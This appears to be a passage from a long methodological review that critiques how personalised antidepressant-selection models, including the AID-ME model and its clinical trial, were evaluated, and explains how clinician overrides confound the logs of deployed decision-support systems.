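Personalising treatment with a rule learned from both trials gained 0.06 points in EMBARC and 0.10 in iSPOT-D over giving everyone sertraline, far below the three-point threshold for clinical importance. Combining the trials accounted for less than 0.01 points of the gain in EMBARC and about 0.03 in iSPOT-D. The estimates for personalised treatment had a standard deviation across splits of about 0.9 points in EMBARC and 0.5 in iSPOT-D. Bian and colleagues also report "benefits" of 1.02 and 1.10 points, but these compare each rule with its opposite. Giving everyone sertraline scores 0.84 and 0.93 on the same measure.

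Even the small gains may be overestimated. The rules used ten brainwave measurements, which the researchers selected by testing how each one interacted with treatment. They describe this selection before splitting the data, so they may have used the test patients' outcomes to choose the measurements. In both trials, rules that used only age, sex, education and symptom severity did worse than giving everyone sertraline.

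It is also hard to put the two trials' patients on a common scale. Patients on sertraline improved by 7.7 points on the Hamilton scale in EMBARC and 12.4 in iSPOT-D. Bian and colleagues suggest that this may be because EMBARC recorded 15 items of the scale and iSPOT-D recorded 17. But those improvements are about 42% and 57% of the trials' average starting scores, so the missing items are unlikely to be the whole explanation. It is also unclear which trial's patients were more depressed at the start, because EMBARC's patients had lower Hamilton scores (18.4 against 21.9) but higher scores on a second depression questionnaire (18.2 against 14.4). The method makes no explicit correction for such differences, although it keeps each trial's outcomes separate when it estimates a rule's value. Neither trial included both venlafaxine and placebo, so the results don't give the value of a rule that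 chooses among all three treatments.

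## An antidepressant-selection model built from pooled trials

Aifred Health, a Montreal company, pooled EMBARC with 21 other studies to build the AID-ME model, which estimates a depressed adult's chance of remission on each of ten antidepressant treatments. AID-ME stands for Artificial Intelligence in Depression – Medication Enhancement, which is also the name of the clinical trial that later tested software containing the model. Benrimoh, Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model for Differential Treatment Benefit Prediction*, describe how they built the model and how much they expected it to help. Most of them worked for Aifred or owned shares in it.

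*Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies that predicted outcomes on two or more antidepressants. Only the AID-ME study had a single model that ranked the treatments for each patient.

### From six drugs to ten treatments

The model builds on an earlier one with six drugs. In *Development of a differential treatment selection model for depression*, Perlman, Mehltretter and colleagues (2024) combined 17 trials from GlaxoSmithKline and Eli Lilly, with 5,032 patients. They left out 13 other trials so that duloxetine and paroxetine wouldn't dominate the data. A patient's chance of having received a given drug therefore depended partly on which trials the researchers kept.

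The trials' data came from 57 questionnaires. Perlman and colleagues grouped questions with similar meanings and put the answers on a common scale by matching either their averages and spreads or their percentiles. This works well if the groups of patients who answered the different questions were alike. If one trial's patients were more anxious than the others and answered a different anxiety question, matching percentiles would erase much of the difference in anxiety, and a model could not adjust for it.

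On held-out patients, the six-drug model had an AUC of 0.70. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who recovered than to one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A logistic regression with the same predictors had an AUC of 0.62.

For the ten-treatment version, the researchers added five studies from academic groups and a US government archive, bringing the total to 9,042 patients. The treatments were eight single drugs and two combinations (escitalopram with bupropion, and venlafaxine with mirtazapine). They excluded patients who took placebo, took less than the recommended dose or left within two weeks. They counted patients as remitted if their last score was below the cutoff on whichever of three depression scales their study used. The studies lasted between 6 and 14 weeks.

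Including more studies reduced the number of predictors they shared. The two groups of sources had 183 variables in common, and 41 remained after the researchers removed those with too many missing values. The final model uses 25 of them, mostly symptoms, plus age, sex and race. It is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 40 units each. For a new patient, the software runs the network once per treatment and lists the treatments in order of predicted remission. The rule to evaluate is therefore to give each patient the treatment at the top of the list, although clinicians using the software can choose any treatment.

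Benrimoh and colleagues trained the model on 7,350 patients, tuned it on 817 and tested it on 875. Its test AUC was 0.65, the minimum they had set in advance. It classified 60% of test patients correctly, compared with 57% for predicting that nobody would recover. Neither figure shows whether the model ranks the treatments correctly.

### What randomisation covered

Every source study either randomised its patients or gave them all the same drug, as the first stage of STAR\*D did with citalopram. Benrimoh and colleagues point out that this removes the bias that arises when clinicians choose treatments for individual patients.

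It doesn't remove differences between studies, so comparing all ten treatments requires assuming that study membership is not a confounder, that is, that patients with the same 25 recorded characteristics would do equally well on the same treatment in any of the studies.

That assumption could be false for several reasons. The studies ran at various times between 1991 and 2016, lasted different lengths of time and measured remission on different scales. STAR\*D also had more patients with chronic or recurrent depression than the other studies, and the 25 characteristics include neither chronicity nor recurrence.

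Placebo patients could have helped test the assumption by showing whether some trials had higher remission rates regardless of treatment. Benrimoh and colleagues dropped them because the model doesn't need a placebo comparison and would never recommend placebo. Dropping them is reasonable for building a list of treatments, but it discards evidence about whether the pooled comparison is fair.

### The "naive" analysis

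The first of the two evaluations uses only predictions. Benrimoh and colleagues used the network to predict each of the 875 test patients' probability of remission under all ten treatments, then averaged the highest probability for each patient. The average was 53.99%, a gain of 10.8 percentage points over the actual remission rate of 43.15% in the pooled data.

This is the direct method, and because it ignores the test patients' outcomes, it is exposed to the winner's curse. The model was reasonably well calibrated, with predicted and actual remission rates differing by an average of 3.4 points across groups of patients. But that comparison can cover only the treatments patients received, and few received the one the model ranked first.

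The model's predicted remission rates seem too high, based on the published numbers. Benrimoh and colleagues report an average gap of 10.8 points between each patient's best and worst predicted treatments. If that gap is correct, the model predicts about 43.2% remission even if every patient gets their worst-ranked treatment, almost the same as the 43.4% observed in the test set. Most of those patients received a treatment ranked above their worst, so the predictions for the treatments they received must average more than 43.2%, and probably more than the observed rate. The reported gap may instead be a mislabelled copy of the gain over the pooled rate, which is also 10.8 points.

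### The "conservative" analysis

The second evaluation uses real outcomes and adapts the cross-validated bootstrap procedure that Kapelner and colleagues designed for a randomised trial of two treatments. In each of 100 bootstrap samples, Benrimoh and colleagues looked for held-out patients who happened to have received the treatment that a newly trained model ranked first. An average of 714 patients per sample, about 9%, matched. Of these, 55.08% had recovered, compared with 43.21% of all patients, a gain of 11.9 percentage points.

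The paper is inconsistent about which patients these were. According to the results section, the analysis used the testing data, but according to the methods section, it used the combined training and validation sets. A note to the results table agrees with the methods section, and so does the number of patients, 8,167, which is the sum of the 7,350 training and 817 validation patients. The analysis therefore did not include the 875 test patients.

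Cross-validation still gives some protection, but the researchers had already used these patients to choose the predictors and tune the network. The problem of duplicated patients in bootstrap samples, mentioned earlier, also applies here.

The bigger problem is that the analysis compares matched patients with everyone else without weighting them. This estimates the rule's value without bias only under conditions that the pooled data don't meet. About 26% of the patients had taken citalopram, 6% escitalopram and 2% each of the combinations, so a patient was about four times as likely to match when a model recommended citalopram as when it recommended escitalopram. The matched patients also come disproportionately from studies that used the top-ranked treatments, while the 43.21% comes from all the studies. If the studies that used top-ranked treatments had higher remission rates for other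 reasons, the difference would appear as a benefit of the model.

The analysis also evaluates a procedure for building models rather than the particular model used in the clinic. This matters because the models varied. Only 494 of the 8,167 patients had taken escitalopram, yet even the bootstrap sample with the fewest matches had 554. Benrimoh and colleagues conclude that most versions of the model must sometimes have ranked a treatment other than escitalopram first, but the deployed model almost never did.

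### Escitalopram for nearly everyone

The deployed model ranked escitalopram first for 860 of the 875 test patients (98%). For the other 15, it ranked venlafaxine with mirtazapine first in seven cases, venlafaxine in five, escitalopram with bupropion in two, and duloxetine in one. The rule is therefore almost the same as giving everyone escitalopram, so its value should be compared with the value of doing that.

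Neither evaluation makes this comparison. Kapelner and colleagues' software can compare a model with the best single treatment, and Kapelner co-wrote the model paper, but the paper compares its model only with the remission rate in the pooled data. The supplement has enough information to estimate what the missing comparison would have shown.

For each drug, it gives the model's accuracy, its sensitivity (the share of recovered patients it classified correctly) and its specificity (the same share for patients who didn't recover). If p is the remission rate, then

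accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity.

For the 50 test patients on escitalopram, the three figures are 0.58, 0.851 and 0.26, which gives a remission rate of 54%, or 27 patients. The same calculation for the 494 escitalopram patients in the training and validation data gives a rate of 55.7%, or 275 patients.

| Measure | Model's first choice | Escitalopram for everyone |
|---|---|---|
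| Average prediction, test patients | 54.0% | about 54% |
| Actual remission among matched patients, training and validation data | 55.1% | 55.7% |
| Actual remission among matched patients, test data | not reported | 54% |

The figure in the top right is inferred from the rankings. Even if escitalopram were 20 points worse than the first choice for each of the 15 exceptions, giving them escitalopram instead would lower the average prediction by only 0.3 points. So the published results give no evidence that personalising the first choice does better than prescribing escitalopram to everyone. They don't rule this out, because the second row compares different groups of matched patients and the estimates are imprecise.

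The test data alone provide little evidence about the deployed rule. Its first choice was nearly always escitalopram, so about 50 test patients received the drug it recommended. With 27 of 50 recovering, the 95% interval for the recovery rate is 40% to 68%, which includes the 43% rate the model was supposed to improve on.

Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that escitalopram is "a main driver" of the predicted improvement. They argue that the model can still help when escitalopram costs too much, interacts with a patient's other drugs or has already failed, because the ranking of the other nine treatments varies between patients. That variation is limited, however. Bupropion came last for 665 of the 875 test patients, and fluoxetine and paroxetine never ranked above fifth. Neither evaluation estimates the value of using the model to choose among the nine.

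### A better drug or easier trials?

Escitalopram might really be better than the other treatments. Benrimoh and colleagues note that Canadian treatment guidelines list it among the more effective first-line antidepressants, and that a meta-analysis of 12 newer antidepressants ranked it near the top for effectiveness and found it easier to tolerate. They also suggest that the first choice would have varied more if the data had included vortioxetine and mirtazapine given on its own.

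The size of its lead is harder to explain this way. By the same calculation from the supplement, remission rates in the pool ranged from about 31% on fluoxetine to 56% on escitalopram, with duloxetine second at 53%. But the supplement cites a larger meta-analysis and says that most antidepressants should work about equally well at the population level. If that is right, much of the 25-point range probably reflects differences between the studies.

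Escitalopram's remission rate is 12 percentage points above the pooled average. Chance is unlikely to be the main reason, because with 544 patients on the drug, the standard error of its rate is about two points. But the published totals don't separate the drug's effect from differences between the trials that used it and those that didn't, so they are compatible with any advantage from zero to 12 points.

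Escitalopram's overall remission rate of 56% could combine very different rates from different trials. Of the 544 escitalopram patients, 271 came from company trials and 273 from the other studies. One of those other studies, CO-MED, randomised patients to escitalopram or to either of the two combinations, according to the Mental Elf, a website about mental health research. Patients on the combinations had remission rates of about 48% and 43% in the pooled data. If escitalopram patients outside the company trials had a similar rate of 45%, the rate in the company trials would have to be 66% to produce the overall 56%. Crediting escitalopram with that higher rate would require knowing how patients on other drugs fared in the same trials. Benrimoh and colleagues don't report remission by drug within each trial, which would be the most direct evidence.

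Benrimoh and colleagues argue against confounding mainly by comparing regression models. A model with only patient-level variables classified 62.7% of patients correctly and had a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of explained variation) of 0.10. Adding features of the studies, such as their location and whether they were blinded, raised these to 64.6% and 0.14. They consider the increase small and unlikely to matter clinically.

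That conclusion doesn't follow. The increase in pseudo-R² is two fifths of the amount contributed by all the patient-level variables. More importantly, a confounder can distort the comparison between drugs without adding much to overall accuracy. It would be more relevant to check whether escitalopram keeps its lead once the regression accounts for each patient's study.

They also suggest that the study features were partly proxies for the drugs. In the two Western European studies, which had lower remission rates, 51% and 42% of patients took bupropion, one of the worst-performing drugs. But they say the patient-level model already included the drug, so this can't easily explain what the study features added. Conversely, bupropion may look bad partly because so many of its patients were in studies with low remission rates.

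Perlman and colleagues were more cautious about the six-drug model. They wrote that the good performance of drugs such as escitalopram "may positively skew the predicted benefit", even though most of the trials had similar entry criteria. They said that only clinical trials could establish the real effect.

Testing on held-out patients doesn't address the problem, because Benrimoh and colleagues chose them at random from the same 22 studies instead of leaving out whole studies. In a review by He and colleagues, only seven of the 19 studies tested a model on separate data, and those tests generally gave more modest results. The review lists only internal validation for the AID-ME model.

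### The AID-ME trial

A randomised trial then tested the model. Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, randomised 47 clinicians at nine sites in Canada and the United States, 25 to use Aifred's software and 22 to a control group. Patients joined the group of the clinician treating them. Randomising clinicians meant that none of them would treat some patients with the software and others without it.

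The software let clinicians follow patients' questionnaire scores over time, consult an algorithm based on Canadian guidelines at every visit, and see the model's ranked predictions when choosing a first treatment. Control clinicians received the questionnaire results as PDF files and the same training on the guidelines. Nobody told patients which group they were in, and the raters who assessed their depression didn't know either.

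The analysis included 61 patients. In the software group, 12 of 42 (28.6%) were in remission when they left the study, compared with none of 19 in the control group (p = 0.012). Symptom scores fell by an average of 12.0 points with the software and 4.9 without it, a large difference but at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05).

The trial ended early because pandemic delays had used up its funding. Clinicians with the software enrolled 53 patients, and control clinicians enrolled 21. Clinicians knew their group before recruiting, so the two groups may have chosen different kinds of patients. The software group's patients were slightly more depressed at the start, which would normally make remission harder. But Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians who were keener to recruit may also have worked harder at treatment.

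The p-value calculation treats the 61 patients as independent, although they shared at most 27 clinicians. Patients of the same clinician often have similar outcomes, and ignoring this tends to make p-values too small. Missing follow-up scores are less of a concern. If we count all 74 patients who entered the trial and assume that those without a follow-up score did not recover, the comparison becomes 12 of 53 against 0 of 21, and the same test still gives a p-value of about 0.015.

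The result depends heavily on there having been no remissions among the 19 control patients. Benrimoh and colleagues argue that this was bad luck, and that the true remission rate in the control group was probably about 10%, as in similar trials. They add that a 10% rate would still leave a difference of almost 20 points, which is what they had expected when planning the trial. But a 10% rate means about two remissions among the 19, and 12 of 42 against 2 of 19 would have given a p-value of about 0.19, making the trial inconclusive.

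### What the trial says about the offline estimate

The offline analyses tried to estimate the AI-alone value, which is the value of a rule when every recommendation is carried out. The trial instead measured a deployment effect, which is the average outcome with the system in use minus the average outcome without it. Clinicians in the trial didn't have to follow the model's ranking or even look at it. They opened the predictions at 67% of first visits and 7% of second visits, and almost never after that. The researchers intended this drop, because the model was only for choosing an initial treatment. Clinicians opened the guideline algorithm at 69% of first visits, 80% of second visits, and about half of final visits.

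The improvement could therefore have come from the algorithm, closer monitoring of symptoms, the model, or some combination of them. Benrimoh and colleagues say future work should separate these effects. Their article doesn't report how often clinicians prescribed the top-ranked treatment, so readers can't tell whether patients who received it did better. Even if they could, the comparison would not be randomised, because clinicians decided when to follow the ranking.

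The size of the difference in remission also gives only weak support to the offline estimate. A standard 95% interval for the difference, ignoring the clustering by clinician, runs from about 8 to 44 points. That range includes the offline gains of 10.8 and 11.9 points, but also gains almost four times as large. The trial also tested more than the model, which weakens the support further.

The offline analyses put remission under the model's recommendations at 54% to 55%, but only 28.6% of the software group reached remission in the trial. The trial's patients were different from those in the offline analyses, so this gap doesn't show that the model's ranking was wrong. The trial's patients all came from psychiatric practices linked to universities or Veterans Affairs hospitals. Most had recurrent depression, and many had other psychiatric conditions. The model can't take earlier treatment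 failures into account.

The trial also can't show whether personalising treatment helps. If the model did improve outcomes, it might have done so by steering clinicians towards escitalopram, which a one-line guideline could also do. To test this, researchers could give both groups the same software but replace the personalised ranking in one group with a fixed list that starts with escitalopram.

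Such a trial would need many more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in remission from 10% to 20%, it would need about 200 patients per group before allowing for clustering, and the benefit of personalising over escitalopram is probably much smaller than ten percentage points. Trials of several hundred patients are feasible. HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation* describes one that randomised 520 adults in Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom to usual care or to a different antidepressant-selection tool. Patients in the tool group were more likely to stay on their medication and had better symptom outcomes in the longer term. That tool combines predictions with patients' own preferences about side effects, so its trial also tested a package rather than the predictions alone.

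## How recommendations change the records of a deployed system

A clinic that adopts a recommendation system for all its patients has no control group, unlike the AID-ME trial, which had a small one. The clinic's main evidence is the log that builds up as clinicians use the system. But the recommendations influence which patients get which treatments, so they affect the data that an analyst would use to judge them.

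### From patient to log

A record in the log comes about in five steps:

1. Someone enters the patient's characteristics, X, into the system. The clinician also notices things that nobody enters.
2. The system computes a recommendation, π(X).
3. The clinician reads the recommendation, or doesn't, and chooses a treatment.
4. The patient takes the treatment, or doesn't.
5. Weeks later, someone measures the outcome, and the log stores it with the characteristics, the recommendation and the prescription.

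Many logs are incomplete. If a log doesn't record whether the clinician opened a recommendation, an analyst can't tell a rejected recommendation from an unread one. In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) reviewed trials in which clinicians could ignore the software. On average, clinicians used it 34% of the times they could have. Only 55 of 443 otherwise eligible studies reported how often clinicians used the software.

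Patients may also not take their medication as prescribed. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a World Health Organization estimate that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness is as low as 50%. After every visit in the AID-ME trial, staff assessed whether patients were taking their medication, which few clinics would do routinely.

Website logs are simpler because the software makes the choice. Narita and colleagues describe algorithms that show the most promising option with probability 1 − ε and otherwise pick another at random. The program sets the propensities, and only the user's recorded characteristics can affect the choice. When a clinician makes the final decision, the program no longer sets the propensities, and unrecorded characteristics of the patient can affect the choice.

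### Three quantities

The average outcome with the system in use is the average of all the outcomes in the log, whichever treatments the clinicians chose. If follow-up is complete, calculating it requires no weighting or model.

The AI-alone value is the value when every recommendation is carried out, written V(π) in the earlier sections. It can be read directly from the log only if nobody ever overrides the system.

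Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, write the deployment effect, which the AID-ME trial measured, as

E[Y | system in use] − E[Y | system not in use].

The log gives the first term. Boeken and colleagues prove that patients' characteristics and outcomes from a period of use can't determine the second term without further assumptions. They also cite a review of medical AI devices that US regulators approved between 2015 and 2020, which found hardly any evaluations done after deployment.

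*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between a human alone, a human with AI and an AI alone. Its trial randomly assigned whether a judge saw a recommendation, which shows how much the recommendations changed the judge's error rate. The error rate of the AI alone can only be bounded, because the judge made every decision.

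### Partial adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model the relation between the three quantities with an adherence level θ, the probability that the clinician follows a recommendation. Otherwise the clinician does what they would have done anyway:

π_in use = θ π_recommended + (1 − θ) π_usual.

For a single decision, if adherence doesn't depend on the patient, the average outcome in use is an average of the AI-alone value and the usual-care value, weighted by the adherence rate. In the two-drug trial, these values were remission rates of 50% for the rule and 43.25% for usual care. With 80% adherence, remission would be 48.65%, so the deployment effect would be 5.4 points, compared with 6.75 points if the rule were always followed.

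When treatment involves a series of decisions, following only some of a system's recommendations can be worse than following all or none of them. Suppose a system recommends drug A and then, at a second visit, an add-on that A needs in order to work. Remission is 60% on A with the add-on and 20% on A without it. Usual care is drug B, which needs no add-on and achieves 50%. If clinicians follow each recommendation half the time, half the patients get B, a quarter get A with the add-on, and a quarter get A without it. Remission is then 45%, compared with 50% under usual care and 60% under the system's full plan. Clinicians would have to follow more than 75% of the recommendations for remission to exceed that of usual care. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even rare deviations from a system's recommendations can be arbitrarily harmful, and that in other cases partial adherence does better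 than both usual care and the full plan.

Their basic model uses the same θ for everyone. In practice, clinicians choose which recommendations to override, and that choice causes the main difficulty with deployment logs.

### Overrides as hidden confounding

A deterministic recommender makes the same recommendation for all patients with the same recorded characteristics. If some of these patients received treatment A and others treatment B, the difference comes from clinicians, who followed the recommendation for some and overrode it for others.

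Every estimator described so far would compare these two groups as though the choice between them were unrelated to how the patients would have fared. But a main reason to keep a clinician in charge is that they may have information about the patient that the system lacks. If they act on that information and nobody records it, unconfoundedness fails.

Suppose drugs A and B work equally well, and 1,000 patients have identical recorded characteristics, so the system recommends A for all of them. Half are robust and have a 60% chance of remission on either drug. The other half are frail and have a 20% chance. The clinicians can see who is frail, but frailty isn't recorded in the log. Because the clinicians worry about giving A to frail patients, they follow the recommendation for 90% of the robust patients and only 50% of the frail ones.

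| | On A | Remissions on A | On B | Remissions on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 robust patients | 450 | 270 | 50 | 30 |
| 500 frail patients | 250 | 50 | 250 | 50 |
| All, as logged | 700 | 320 (45.7%) | 300 | 80 (26.7%) |

In the log, A looks 19 points better than B. An analyst who weights by the logged propensity of 0.7 estimates the AI-alone value as (320/0.7)/1,000 = 45.7%. The true value is 40%, which is also the average outcome with the system in use. A larger log would not remove this error.

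If the log included frailty, the propensities would be 0.9 for robust patients and 0.5 for frail ones. The estimate would then be (270/0.9 + 50/0.5)/1,000 = 40%, which is correct.

The doubly robust estimator doesn't correct this error. An outcome model fitted to the log predicts 45.7% remission on A, which matches the observed rate, so the average residual is zero and the estimate stays at 45.7%. If the model instead predicted the true 40%, the patients on A would have done 5.7 points better than predicted, and the correction would bring the estimate back to 45.7%. The correction assumes that the patients who received A are representative of others with the same characteristics, but here they are healthier.

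The error makes the system look better than it is because the clinicians overrode it for patients with a poor outlook. A developer could truthfully report that 46% of patients recovered when clinicians followed the recommendation and 27% when they didn't, even though following it made no difference to any patient's recovery. If clinicians had mostly overridden it for robust patients, the system would have looked harmful.

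### Why clinicians override

Some overrides do not bias the analysis. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet review three explanations for overrides: people have information that the system lacks, they have different aims, or they dislike taking advice from algorithms. A clinician who ignores every recommendation out of dislike creates variation that is almost as good as random, if that clinician's patients are similar to other clinicians' patients. Overrides based on private information about a patient's outlook create confounding. Overrides based on a different aim, such as avoiding weight gain, also create confounding if the patients they apply to tend to recover more or less often than others.

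One possible remedy is to ask clinicians for their reasons. *Empowering rural physicians through an AI-assisted intervention for deprescribing in older adults* is a protocol for a study of stopping unnecessary medicines. Physicians in the study record whether they adopted each recommendation fully, partly or not at all. If they didn't adopt it fully, they give a reason, such as the patient's preference, competing treatment priorities or a safety concern.

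These notes would help show which variables are missing from the log, but they can't replace those variables. In the example, clinicians would write "frail" beside the 250 frail patients who received B, but not beside the 250 who received A, because there was no override to explain. The analyst would still not know how many of the 700 patients on A were frail. The analyst can adjust for frailty only if the clinic records it for every patient before the clinician chooses a treatment.

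Asking clinicians for their reasons when they override a recommendation can also change what they do. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* describes a review of 162 randomised trials in which the more successful systems tended to require a justification for overriding them. If the requirement itself makes clinicians less likely to override, adding it to a system changes how the treatment decisions in the logs are made.

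### What would have happened without the system

The deployment effect raises a separate problem. Change the example so that B suits frail patients better, giving them a 40% chance of remission instead of 20%, and leave everything else the same. The log now shows 320 remissions among 700 patients on A (45.7%) and 130 among 300 on B (43.3%), or 45% overall. The AI-alone value is still 40%, so the overrides are doing good. How much good the system does depends on what the clinicians would have prescribed without it:

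| Prescribing without the system | Remission without it | Remission with it | Deployment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for robust patients, B for frail ones | 50% | 45% | −5 points |
| A or B at random | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| A for everyone | 40% | 45% | +5 points |

All three clinics would produce the same log. In the top row, the system's recommendations do harm by dissuading clinicians from giving B to half of their frail patients, but the logged remission rate is still slightly higher on the recommended drug.

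Boeken and colleagues show that an analyst with extra information can estimate what patients' outcomes would have been without the system. The analyst needs a set of variables, which they call a domain pivot, that accounts for all of the system's influence on the outcome. In the example, the set is the treatment, frailty and the other recorded characteristics. The analyst uses the log to estimate how outcomes depend on these variables, then averages the predictions over the treatments that patients would have received without the system.

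To find out what those treatments would have been, the clinic can ask each clinician to enter an intended treatment before the recommendation appears. The log would then distinguish the three clinics in the table, but it must also record frailty. Without frailty, an analyst studying the clinic in the top row would estimate 45.7% remission for every intended prescription of A and 43.3% for every intended prescription of B. The analyst would then estimate 44.5% remission without the system and conclude that the system raises remission by half a point, when it actually lowers it by five points. For each kind of patient, the log must also include enough who received each treatment that clinicians would have chosen for them.

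### Overlap shrinks as adherence rises

If clinicians follow the system for 95% of patients with given characteristics, and there is only one alternative treatment, each patient who gets the alternative has a weight of 20. At 99% adherence, the weight is 100. With ten treatments, the patients who don't get the recommended one are split among nine alternatives, so their average weight is larger still.

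High adherence makes the AI-alone value of the deployed rule easier to estimate, because almost everyone received the recommended treatment. It is harder to evaluate alternatives, such as usual care or a new version of the model. Suppose the log covers 10,000 patients, there are again only two treatments, and a new version would change the recommendation for 2,000 of the patients.

| Adherence to the old version | Patients who received the new version's different choice | Weight of each | Effective sample size for the new version |
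|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 20 | 2,065 |
| 99% | 20 | 100 | 481 |

Even these effective sample sizes overstate the evidence available for comparing the two versions. The versions agree about the other 8,000 patients, so the comparison depends entirely on how the 2,000 would fare on each treatment. The only direct evidence about the new version's choices for them comes from the 100 or 20 patients whose recommendations were overridden.

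Those patients may also be unusual. In the earlier example of two equally good drugs, with 5,000 robust and 5,000 frail patients, suppose clinicians now override the system for only 40 robust patients and 160 frail ones, so that adherence is 98%. The estimate for A is 40.2%, close to the true 40%. The estimate for B is 28%, because it comes from 200 patients who are mostly frail. Greater adherence has almost removed the bias in the estimate for the recommended drug but left a large bias in the estimate for the alternative.

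### When the recommendation itself affects the outcome

Writing the outcome as Y(a) means assuming that a recommendation can affect the patient only by changing the treatment. In their bail study, Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise assume that the recommendation can affect an arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. They point out that this assumption would fail if the judge told the person about the recommendation and that changed the person's behaviour. Similarly, a clinician might show a patient a predicted 60% chance of remission, which might make the patient more hopeful and more willing to keep taking the pills.

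In the AID-ME trial, patients didn't know which group they were in, and Benrimoh and colleagues didn't tell clinicians what outcomes the trial would measure or how large a benefit to expect. A clinic that uses the software routinely has no reason to hide its use from patients.

A system can also change parts of a patient's care that the log doesn't record. Aifred's software displayed standard doses as well as the ranking, so "escitalopram" in its records might mean a better-managed course of the drug than it would in another clinic's records. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two hospital examples. In one, a model predicts that a patient is likely to be readmitted, so staff arrange extra follow-up and the patient stays well. In the other, a model predicts that a patient will die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. If the log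 omitted the follow-up or the withdrawal of treatment, an analyst could mistake the effects of those decisions for effects of whatever treatment it did record.

A patient's outcome may depend on the system's recommendation as well as the treatment, so Y(r, a) denotes the outcome when the system recommends r and the patient receives a. The system makes the same recommendation for all patients with the same recorded characteristics. If it recommends A for such a group, the log contains their outcomes on B only when B was given against the system's advice. An analyst who uses those outcomes to evaluate a new version that recommends B must assume that B works just as well when a clinician chooses it against the system's advice as when the system recommends it.

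### Clinicians who change with experience

Clinicians may come to trust a system more or less over months of use, which changes the propensities. Time can then confound the comparison, as trial membership did in the pooled trials. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the system recommends A to everyone. In the first half of the year, clinicians follow it for 500 of 1,000 patients, and remission is 40% on either drug. In the second half, they follow it for 900 of 1,000, and remission is 50% on either drug because the clinic has hired more nurses. Over the year, remission is 46.4% on A and 41.7% on B. An analyst can remove this false gap by using separate propensities for each period, as long as the changes in practice are gradual enough, or well enough documented, to divide the log sensibly.

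Clinicians don't necessarily learn from experience how good the system is. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) in which a decision-maker learns whether the machine was right only if they act, for instance by taking a biopsy. Someone who decides against a biopsy gets no result to compare with the machine's advice. In some situations, even a rational decision-maker never discovers how accurate the machine is and keeps overruling it indefinitely. Clinicians' low adherence to a system's recommendations is therefore weak evidence that the system is bad.

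The average outcome without the system can change too. Clinicians may learn from the recommendations and prescribe differently even with the software off, or they may get out of practice at choosing treatments themselves. "Without the system" could then mean either a clinic that never had it or one that has just lost it, and the deployment effect would be different for each.

### How much advice changes prescribing

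A high rate of agreement with a system doesn't show that the system influenced anyone. In the bail study in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. If a court always showed the recommendations, its log would record about 75% agreement, even though showing them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Seeing the recommendations didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Following every recommendation would have been worse, because the system too often recommended cash bail for people who would not have reoffended.

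Clinical software has had similarly modest effects. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* cites an analysis of 122 studies in which these systems increased the share of patients receiving the desired care by 5.8%. If a system changes treatment for about 6% of patients and raises their chance of remission by ten percentage points, the overall remission rate rises by only 0.6 points. Some systems have more influence. In *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning*, physicians' choices agreed with an AI tool's advice on bloodstream infections in 79 of 90 cases, and treatment changed in 62.

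For antidepressants, the most direct evidence comes from *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021). They gave 220 US prescribers, mostly psychiatrists, written descriptions of patients and scored their treatment choices from 0 to 1 against the views of five experts. The recommendations came from a simulated model that was right two thirds of the time.

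| Who chose | Average score |
|---|---|
| Simulated model alone | 0.667 |
| Clinicians without advice | 0.357 |
| Clinicians with advice, overall | 0.356 |
| – when the advice was right | 0.384 |
| – when the advice was wrong | 0.299 |

By this measure, the AI-alone value was almost twice the value in use, and the deployment effect was zero. The loss from bad advice was statistically significant, but the small gain from good advice was not. Explanations didn't protect clinicians from bad advice, and clinicians scored lowest, at 0.262, when wrong advice came with a list of the patient features behind it. The study measured agreement with experts rather than patients' outcomes, but similar results are common. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person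 or the AI alone, especially when making decisions.

Adherence also varied greatly among clinicians. Those who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar. A propensity model that ignores the clinician's identity would average over these differences.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) also provides direct evidence that overrides are selective. In a simulated ward, 38 intensive-care physicians saw 228 recommended doses for patients with sepsis, a third of them deliberately unsafe. The physicians said they would stop a machine from giving 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. At those rates, they would have let through about 108 safe doses and 13 unsafe ones. Unsafe doses would then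 be 11% of the recommendations that went ahead, compared with 33% if the AI had acted alone, so a log of the followed recommendations would make the system look much safer than it is. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the unsafe doses were extreme, which may have inflated the stopping rate, and subtler mistakes would be harder to catch.

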